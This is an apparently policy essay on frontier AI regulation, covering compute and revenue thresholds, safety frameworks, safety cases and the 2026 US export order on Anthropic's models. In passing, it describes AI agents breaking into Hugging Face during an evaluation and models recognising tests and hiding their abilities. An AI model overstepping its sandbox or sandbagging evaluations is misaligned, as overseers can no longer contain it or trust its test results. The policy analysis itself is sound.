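A disclosure law produces evidence only from the companies it covers, so drafters have to choose a trigger, a measurable fact that brings a developer or model under the law. Setting it too low burdens the makers of harmless models, while setting it too high misses dangerous ones. California's legislators knowingly accepted some risk of missing dangerous models. They wrote in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in the future and may need another law.

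### Possible triggers

Laws most often use training computation to decide which models they cover, largely because developers can estimate it in advance. Companies have to reserve chips for a large training run, so they know roughly how much computation it will use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that the measure combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number, though the Commission also calls it an "imperfect proxy" for capability. Legislators pair it with a test of generality so that the law doesn't cover a large weather model or chess program.

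Company revenue is easy to check, and a revenue test spares startups. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives that reason for adding a $100 million revenue test to SB 53. Legislators later raised the threshold to $500 million. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a laboratory funded by investors could train a frontier model without selling anything. SB 53 also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose sales pass $500 million in February does not face the heavier duties until the following January.

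A test based on research spending would cover that laboratory. Michigan's pending H.B. 4668 covers developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all their models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the bill's sponsors had DeepSeek's R1 in mind, since its reported cost of $6 million left out hundreds of earlier experiments. The drawbacks of a spending test are that outsiders cannot easily see how a company divides its costs between models, and that the same money buys more computation as chips improve.

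Tested capability is closest to what legislators care about. The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties for models on those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, without any amendment to the law. However, because the standard is relative, a model could stop qualifying when better ones appear, even though it is as dangerous as before. A developer also cannot be sure whether a model will qualify until it has trained it, and a model that detects it is being tested may score below its true capability.

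The number of users matters for harms that grow with the audience, such as manipulation or bad medical advice. The EU counts a model's "reach" among the sources of systemic risk, its term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. User counts are a poor test for catastrophic risk, because a single user may be able to build a weapon with a model's help, and a model used only inside the company that developed it has no outside users.

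Deciding what the law covers by area of use works better for a hiring tool than for a general-purpose model, as the EU found after its 2021 proposal. As European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains, the EU now regulates AI systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities.

Drafters can combine triggers to offset these weaknesses. Computation works well as a first filter because companies can apply it themselves. A capability test can then cover dangerous models that used less computation, and drafters can base the weight of a company's duties on its revenue or spending. California uses computation and revenue but has no capability test.

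### The thresholds in force

| Jurisdiction | Computation threshold | Other tests | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10^25 operations for systemic-risk duties | High-impact capabilities; the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold | 2 August 2025 |
| California | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | More than 10^26 | Same as California | 1 January 2027 |
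| Illinois | More than 10^26 | Same as California | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The EU also has a lower tier for general-purpose models without systemic risk. The Commission normally places a model there if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Amendments that became law on 27 March 2026 replaced the cost test with California's revenue test (LegiPlex, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July, uses nearly the same definitions. A company can therefore do one calculation for all three states, but any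 flaw in California's definition now exists in all three.

The EU has kept its threshold at 10^25, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the text as amended in July 2026. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026, tens of models were about to pass the existing threshold, but the Commission had not committed to updating it (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

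### Estimating training computation

The usual estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the model. The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, so their estimates should count only those parameters.

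| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1 trillion (10^12) | 200 billion (2 × 10^11) |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion (2 × 10^13) | 30 trillion (3 × 10^13) |
| Operations | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Above the EU threshold? | Yes | Yes |
| Above the California, New York and Illinois threshold? | Yes | No |

The larger model is just above the states' threshold. The Commission lets developers' estimates be off by up to 30%, and with that margin the true figure could be between 0.84 × 10^26 and 1.56 × 10^26. SB 53's definition has no margin of error, which could lead to disputes about a model this close to the threshold. The smaller model would exceed the EU's threshold even if the estimate were 30% too high.

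The Commission also lets developers estimate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. Its annex uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes that chips reach half of that in training. At that rate, 100,000 chips would pass the EU's threshold in just over two days and California's in about 23. A regulator who knew the size of a data centre could use this method to check a developer's figure.

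### How thresholds go wrong

#### Computation after pre-training

Developers usually apply the formula to pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. They then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. California and the Commission both count this later computation. The Commission also counts the computation used to generate private training data, including samples the developer discarded. Suppose pre-training takes 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning takes another 3 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over California's threshold, but a developer or outside analyst who counted only pre-training would think the model was under it. If the total from chip records is well above the formula's result, some computation may have been left out.

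Neither California nor the EU counts the computation a model uses to answer a question. A model given more time to reason may solve harder problems without further training, so its capability can rise while its legal status stays the same. Regulators could detect this by testing the same model with short and long limits on its reasoning. If the model produces a dangerous result only under the long limit, its training computation understates the hazard.

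#### Small models that learn from large ones

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The Commission's guidelines exclude the computation used to train the larger model from the smaller model's total. Suppose a model with 20 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated privately by the 1-trillion-parameter model above. Its own training takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Generating the private data adds roughly 2 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter per token. The total of 3.2 × 10^24 is under a third of the EU's threshold, although the small model learned from the outputs of a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train.

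An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing, but New York's legislators removed the provision. CSIS points out that naming one technique would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways. A capability test avoids that problem by identifying small models that score close to their larger teachers on dangerous capabilities, whatever method their developers used.

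#### Efficiency gains

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed computation threshold misses a growing number of capable models. Regulators can detect this when a model below the threshold matches covered models on the same hazard tests. Cheaper chips also let more companies pass the threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier. This is likely happening if most covered models trail far behind the best ones.

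The EU partly remedies the second problem by letting a provider contest its classification by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider cannot win by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

There is too little public data to show how well the 10^26 threshold works. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above it (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. Epoch AI can list only models whose computation it can estimate, so these figures are not enough to support CSIS's conclusion that California's law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, is not among the three but may still exceed the threshold. California has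 recognised the difficulty. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that when the state reviews its definitions, it must consider whether companies can tell that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it.

#### Open-weight models from abroad

SB 53 does not exempt developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying or modification. EU law relieves some open-source developers of paperwork, but not if their models pose systemic risk. It also covers foreign developers that put models on the EU market and requires them to appoint a representative there. New York's amended act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) applies to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or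 in part" in the state. As written, that could include a Chinese model running on a New York company's own servers.

In practice, the developer may be below the computation or revenue threshold, and a state has little leverage over a company with no staff or assets there. Most people who modify the weights aren't covered either. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold, which seems to exclude a company that lightly retrains another's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts the EU's cutoff for modifiers at one-third of the original model's training computation. For the model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the cutoff is 4 × 10^25, far more than anyone would need to remove its safeguards.

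New York will soon have a way to find this gap. Large frontier developers must file disclosure statements, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. If companies in New York are running a highly capable model whose developer is not on the list, the law probably doesn't cover that model.

#### Internal deployment

A law that applies only when a model is released misses models that a company uses only in-house. California avoids this by treating a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a frontier model. New York uses the same definition but requires some connection to the state, so its law might not cover a model that a company trains and runs entirely in California.

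The EU's position is less clear. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main pre-training run, and a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. So a company preparing a European release has duties during training, but one that keeps a model for its own research may have none.

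The clearest sign of this failure is an incident involving a model that no public report describes. California's incident form must record whether the incident involved internal use. If such incidents become common, a law that covers models only after release will apply too late.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Coverage also depends on which harms a developer has to consider. SB 53's safety frameworks deal only with catastrophic risk, so a covered company can leave out every other danger. To count as catastrophic, a single incident must cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of property damage, and it must result from a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control.

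In this list of causes, only the weapons category covers a model that helps a person do harm. If a criminal closely directs a model through an attack on a power grid, the attack falls outside the definition because it has human oversight, however many people die. The table applies the definition to some hypothetical cases.

| Hypothetical harm | Within California's definition? | Other law that may apply |
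|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help to a group whose biological weapon kills 200 people | Yes | Criminal law |
| Unsupervised AI agents destroy $2 billion of property in one cyberattack | Yes | Computer crime and negligence law |
| A criminal directs a model through a grid attack that kills 60 people | No, because a person is overseeing it | Computer crime and homicide law |
| Unsupervised agents commit 1,000 unrelated frauds of $2 million each | Probably not, because each is a separate incident | Fraud and consumer protection law |
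| A chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide | No | Negligence and product liability law |
| A hiring tool rejects applicants because of their race | No | Civil rights law |

California also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, losses in share value. Another exclusion covers information available in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore rely on it if a textbook contains the same instructions, but not if only a rival's chatbot provides them. The exclusion is less likely to apply if the model has combined scattered public facts into a working plan, because the plan may not exist elsewhere in a similar form.

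The three states set the threshold at more than 50 casualties, whereas some earlier bills required at least 100 deaths. The EU sets no number. Its definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and its code of practice adds large-scale manipulation. A developer may therefore have to assess a model's ability to manipulate voters under EU rules but not under California's.

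A narrow definition makes a law easier to pass and keeps a small regulator focused on disasters that other laws handle badly. It can also lead to disputes about scale. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, their conduct resembled the unsupervised cyberattack described in SB 53, but the harm was far below the legal threshold. A company could treat such an event as a minor security failure or as a warning that a much larger attack is foreseeable. The definition supports the second reading because it covers the risk of a disaster, even if none has happened, but no court has yet ruled on the question.

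Drafters who choose a narrow definition should make clear that they are not permitting the harms it leaves out. New York's act does this by preserving all duties and remedies under other laws. Victims cannot sue under the act itself, so they have to rely on those other laws for compensation.

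## Writing the safety duties

Once drafters have decided which developers a law covers, they need to decide what those developers must do. The mildest duty is to publish a safety framework. Drafters can also require developers to follow their published frameworks, or to assess each model's risk before release and before internal use, whatever their frameworks contain. The strictest option is for the state to set risk limits that every developer must meet.

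Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will test whether a model helps untrained people make a biological weapon, and that it will not release a model that doubles their success rate. Under a duty to publish, the company complies by posting that text on its website. Under a duty to follow the framework, it must run the test and hold back a model that fails, but it can change "doubles" to "triples" before the next model. Under a duty to assess risks, it must test whether the model helps people make biological weapons even if its framework never mentions them. Only a limit set by the state lets someone outside the company decide whether doubling is too much.

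| Duty | During training | Before internal use | At release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Explain how it protects and tests the model | Explain how it decides whether staff may use the model | Explain how it decides whether to release | Publish changes to the framework |
| Follow the framework | Take the precautions it described | Apply its own test for internal use | Apply its own test for release | Keep to the framework until it changes it |
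| Assess risk | Test at fixed points | Finish an assessment first | Finish an assessment first | Reassess when the model or the evidence changes |
| Meet state limits | Keep the model contained to a required standard | Do not use a model that exceeds the limit | Do not release a model that exceeds the limit | Fix or withdraw a model that turns out to exceed it |

### What California requires

SB 53 imposes the duties to publish and to follow, and a weak form of the duty to assess. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to say "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks".

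A large developer's framework has to cover most of a model's life, starting before release. It must describe how the company protects the model's weights from theft or tampering by outsiders and its own staff, what thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous capability, and what precautions it takes when a model reaches one. It must also explain how the company reviews those precautions when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight. Other required topics include outside testers, incident response and the internal management that makes sure staff carry out these measures.

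Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report must state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, and give the public a way to contact the company. A small developer can therefore comply without discussing the model's risks. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Because companies may publish the report at launch, outsiders are not guaranteed any time to object beforehand.

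Large developers report on internal use through the confidential summaries they send to the Office of Emergency Services. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but legislators dropped that provision to meet opponents' concerns. The default schedule is quarterly, so a company could use a new model internally for most of a quarter before telling the state about its risks.

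The company itself chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the test, decides whether its precautions are good enough and summarises the result. The Attorney General can enforce a framework, but no state official can reject one for being too weak. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could compare the published and full versions.

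The rule on changes is even looser, giving a developer 30 days after it materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification. This seems to let a company relax a threshold, release a model under the relaxed version and tell the public up to a month later. A court might hold that the published version binds the company until it publishes another. Drafters elsewhere could avoid the question by adding one sentence that delays any loosening of a framework until some weeks after the change is published.

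### What the EU code adds

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, and keep the models secure. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into ten commitments. A provider that doesn't sign must show the AI Office another adequate way of meeting the duties. Meta refused to sign the code, citing legal uncertainty and measures it thought went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

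A signatory must have its framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has reached or will reach the computation threshold. While developing the model, it runs lighter tests at points fixed in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. It must then assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It compares the results with criteria for acceptable risk and commits to continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risks meet those criteria. The AI Office should have a model report setting out the company's reasoning by the time the model reaches the market. The company must update this report if later evidence undermines it.

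Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the EU also relies on self-grading. The main difference from California is that the AI Office sees the reasoning behind a release and, since August 2026, has been able to demand further measures if it finds that reasoning poor. The public sees less information than in California, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

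### How a safety case works

In the model report, a signatory must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. This comes close to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

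A safety case consists of a main claim, the smaller claims that make it up, and evidence for each of those. The table sketches a safety case that releasing a certain model will not noticeably help anyone make a biological weapon.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives untrained people little help | Trials of people working with and without the model | A later trial in which better prompting makes the model much more useful |
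| The trials would have revealed a dangerous ability | Engineers trained a copy to do its best on the same tasks | Signs that the model recognised the tests and held back |
| Criminals cannot get a more dangerous version | Hired attackers failed to steal the weights or disable the safeguards | A theft, or a published method of getting past the safeguards |

With a checklist, a regulator would ask whether the company ran the trials, trained the copy and hired the attackers. The company could truthfully tick all three boxes for a model that had recognised the tests and hidden its ability. In a safety case, the company would have to argue that this had not happened, and a sceptical reader would know which step to challenge. A safety case also makes it easier to see how doubts about each step combine. If a company is 95% sure of one step and 90% sure of each of the other two, and its doubts are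 independent, it should be about 77% sure the whole argument holds. The remaining 23% is not the chance of disaster, since the argument can fail without anyone building a weapon.

Checklists have advantages for a small regulator. Staff can apply them quickly and treat every company alike, and a missing item is easy to prove in court. A safety case needs a reader skilled enough to find its flaws, which its author has a strong incentive to hide.

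People who write a safety case may also fool themselves. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, although engineers had completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

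*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper by Joshua Clymer and co-authors, describes several ways to argue that a model is safe. The easiest is to show that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, but this argument will stop working as models become more capable. Developers will then have to argue that their controls would stop a dangerous model from causing one, or that the model can do harm but will not. Both are harder to show, especially now that models more often detect when they are being tested. A law that requires a safety case should therefore provide for the possibility that a company cannot write a convincing one, because otherwise the company will write an unconvincing one and release the model.

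### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026 would give larger developers more duties. Trahan's summary describes three tiers, based on the size of a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports |
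| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | A framework that meets federal minimum requirements; a yearly compliance audit; registration; reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuous outside assessment of whether its precautions are adequate |

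Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, defended this design in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He wanted to reach the handful of companies with the most powerful models and spare startups. But a developer must pass both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier, so an investor-funded laboratory that spent $5 billion and had no revenue would remain in the lowest tier. According to the auditing group AVERI, whose reaction the Governor of California published, California's November recommendations avoid this problem because heavy spending on AI research alone would make a company a large developer.

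The two upper tiers have different kinds of duties. For a large developer, the auditor checks whether the company did what its framework describes, so a company with a poor framework could pass. A very large developer must also satisfy an outside assessor that its precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

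This test sets no upper limit on risk, because large enough benefits can justify any level of it. With the earlier illustrative figures, a 1% yearly chance of a $1,000 billion disaster is an expected loss of $10 billion a year, so a model with more than $10 billion of projected yearly benefits would pass. At a 5% yearly chance, the projected benefits would have to exceed $50 billion, which a company selling AI to whole industries might well forecast. The developer is also likely to supply much of the evidence about benefits. It would share those benefits with its customers, while the risk would fall on everyone. A drafter who wants to protect people other than the developer and its customers needs to limit the risk itself, however large the benefits.

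The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a different gap, the lack of a specific duty to contain models. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam had responded by pushing for new wording on containment, meaning measures to keep a model inside its test environment. He also wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September, but that did not happen. SB 53 has the same gap, because it requires a developer to describe how it handles the risk of a model getting around oversight but not to isolate its agents in any particular way. A containment duty would require a specific precaution instead of letting the company choose its own, as a general duty to manage risk does.

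Trahan put forward a revised FRONTIER Act in November. Obernolte is in talks but has not formally joined it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three serious frontier bills in Congress because it contains no binding federal safety standards. The July version did call for minimum requirements for frameworks, but an agency can require a company to have a threshold for biological weapons without saying where the threshold should be. The revised bill sets only a floor, so California could still set stricter duties, and weak federal ones would do less damage than under the July version.

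### Promises that companies rewrote

The central duty in both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act comes from the industry. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three companies used the same basic plan, which was to name a dangerous capability, test for it, and apply stronger safeguards once a model has it. The contents that SB 53 requires in a framework follow that plan closely. A company can also meet the law's transparency duty with a system card, the document developers already publish about a model's tests and limits.

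By copying company practice, legislators avoided having to invent a method, and companies could hardly call a duty unworkable when they already claimed to fulfil it. The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote adds that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, which is a reason to let them design their own risk management and have public bodies verify the results.

But companies have also changed their frameworks in ways that made them weaker:

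- In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the dangerous capabilities its framework tracks. It also added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.
- In May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that it no longer had to protect the model's weights against some sophisticated insiders.
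- In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, which was to stop training more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them.

Google kept its framework but published the evidence late. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. It explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. SB 53 would probably now require the report on the day of such a release, because the law applies when a developer makes a model available to others, whatever the developer calls the release.

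The companies gave reasons for these changes. OpenAI thought its usage rules were a better way to deal with persuasion. It also promised to lower its requirements only after confirming that the risks had changed, to announce any reduction, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense to keep one-sided commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also found that the science of testing had not produced the clear thresholds it had hoped for in 2023. It replaced its old promise with a commitment to publish regular risk reports and open some of them to outside review.

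The argument from competition supports a law that binds every developer, but the argument about testing is harder to answer. Anthropic made its 2023 promise before anyone knew how to tell when a model had crossed the relevant threshold. If a legislature had copied that promise into law, it would now be enforcing a threshold that nobody could identify. Some changes that look like weakening are repairs to rules that were written too early.

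Even so, the companies loosened their promises as they became harder to keep, which is the main reason for duties that a company cannot rewrite. SB 53 solves only part of the problem, because it binds a company only to the framework it publishes to comply with the law, and the company can change that framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. It could then drop its promise about training without breaching its duty to follow the SB 53 framework, even though the law was in force. A company that expects the state to enforce its framework has a reason to keep its ambitious promises in a separate, voluntary document.

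### Standards set by the state

In November, the Governor of California proposed that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards. A company could still write its own framework, but its safeguards would have to meet the state's minimum. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations with four outside advisers, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University.

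The announcement refers to "all AI companies", which, taken literally, would include thousands of startups that SB 53 deliberately leaves out. Legislators will presumably narrow the scope, since a baseline written for frontier models would make little sense for a company that sells a scheduling assistant.

The obvious objection to setting safety duties is that no one yet knows the right standards, and Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds supports this. The objection is strongest against numerical limits. No study can yet convert a model's score on a biology test into a probability that people will die, so a state that banned models above a given score would be guessing where to set the limit.

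Companies already guess at thresholds under the same uncertainty. A company can correct a bad guess faster than a state can, but it also gains more from setting the threshold too high, because it has a product to sell. California could make its own mistakes easier to correct by letting an agency set the standards by regulation, so that changing one would not take a new statute.

The objection has much less force against minimum practices. Legislators do not need a new science of measurement to require a developer to isolate agents during security tests, to assess a model before its own staff use it widely, or to give notice before loosening a threshold. Some companies already do these things, and a baseline would require the rest to do them. It would not set an acceptable level of risk, but it would stop a company from dropping these precautions because a rival had.

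Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy want to go further. Their draft SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards before internal use as well as before release. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long. The delay would give officials time to write the standards, which do not exist yet. But at its average pace since ChatGPT, OpenAI alone would release four or five more flagship models before the standards applied.

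## Deciding when the state may stop or slow a developer

Safety duties govern how a developer works. Some legislators also want officials to be able to stop or slow that work. They have proposed powers to approve models before release, shut them down in an emergency, cap the pace of development, and ban some systems outright. California's SB 53 grants none of these powers. Congress has passed no frontier safety law, yet in June 2026 the federal government took Anthropic's two most powerful models off the market for almost three weeks.

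### Approval before release

#### The events of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House prepared an executive order on reviewing such models before release, which President Trump was due to sign on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and give China the lead.

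Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model, and the final version cut this to 30, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works as follows:

- The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability.
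- A developer that joins the voluntary framework gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.
- Nothing in the framework authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models.
- Nobody can enforce the order against the government in court.

The test covers only hacking, so a model dangerous only in biology would fall outside the framework. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objected on 8 June that the order relied on broad executive discretion and was an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

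Four days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. Anthropic reportedly could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone late that night.

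The explanation for the order still rests partly on unconfirmed reports. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on Mythos 5. The White House worried that China could use it. Anthropic thought the weaknesses were minor and also present in other companies' models. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

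It did not publish the legal basis either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely one. Commerce regularly uses that act to notify chip companies by private letter that they need a licence for particular customers, but it had never issued an order this broad. Congress exempted decisions under the act from notice and comment and from most of the usual court review, so Anthropic would have had little chance of a quick appeal.

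On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a 30 June letter that its models no longer needed a licence (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but had not published it when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) appeared in Lawfare on 13 October.

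Conner, who works at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the government now sets the standard, decides who gets early access and says when the public may have a model, although no single step created a licence. In his view, the government's treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done*, published in June 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached much the same conclusion.

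The evidence for the threat is circumstantial. OpenAI had promised within days of the order's signing to give the government early access, so it might have cooperated without one. But the order asked only for early access. Holding back a public launch until officials agreed went further, and no published rule provided for it. Conner's description therefore fits what happened to GPT-5.6, even if OpenAI's motives are unclear.

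#### What a statute would add

Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that another administration might have acted the same way against Mythos. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). The dispute is mostly about procedure, which a statute can set.

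| Element | Practice in summer 2026 | What a statute could require |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A classified hacking test; no published test for the export order | A public list of dangerous capabilities, with sensitive test details in a confidential annex |
| Reasons | None published | Written findings to the developer at once, and a public summary soon after |
| Deadline | 30 days for early access; no published limit on the export order or the hold on GPT-5.6 | A fixed period, after which the restriction ends unless officials renew it on fresh evidence |
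| Appeal | No rights under the executive order; little court review under export law | Prompt review by judges who can see the secret evidence |

Drafters also have to decide what happens when the agency misses its deadline. An understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through if silence counts as approval, but officials can block a company by doing nothing if it counts as refusal. One compromise is to treat silence as approval but let the agency extend the deadline once if it names a specific danger it is still investigating.

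In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections. The Supreme Court required such protections in film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor had to decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and prove that the film was not protected speech. A licensing law with these rules would be easier to defend if a court later decided that weights are speech.

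Clear procedure also limits favouritism. Conner warns that under secret rules a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a competitor of a company he had invested in. He wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to override a restriction.

The main objection to approval is delay. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a company that submits a model for review releases it later than one that doesn't, and they doubt that the government has enough testers. They cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, a 90-day review would leave about six models under examination at any time, compared with two for a 30-day review. They still think review is worthwhile despite these problems, because a government without a settled process would improvise under pressure when a threat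 appeared. They published that warning 17 days before the export order.

A release approval also comes too late for some hazards. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before there was a release for an official to refuse. The power to refuse a release matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

### Emergency shutdown

A shutdown power lets officials act after a model is running. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to have a model withdrawn. California's November recommendations include an emergency shutdown power. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom urged Congress to adopt the plan or treat it as a minimum.

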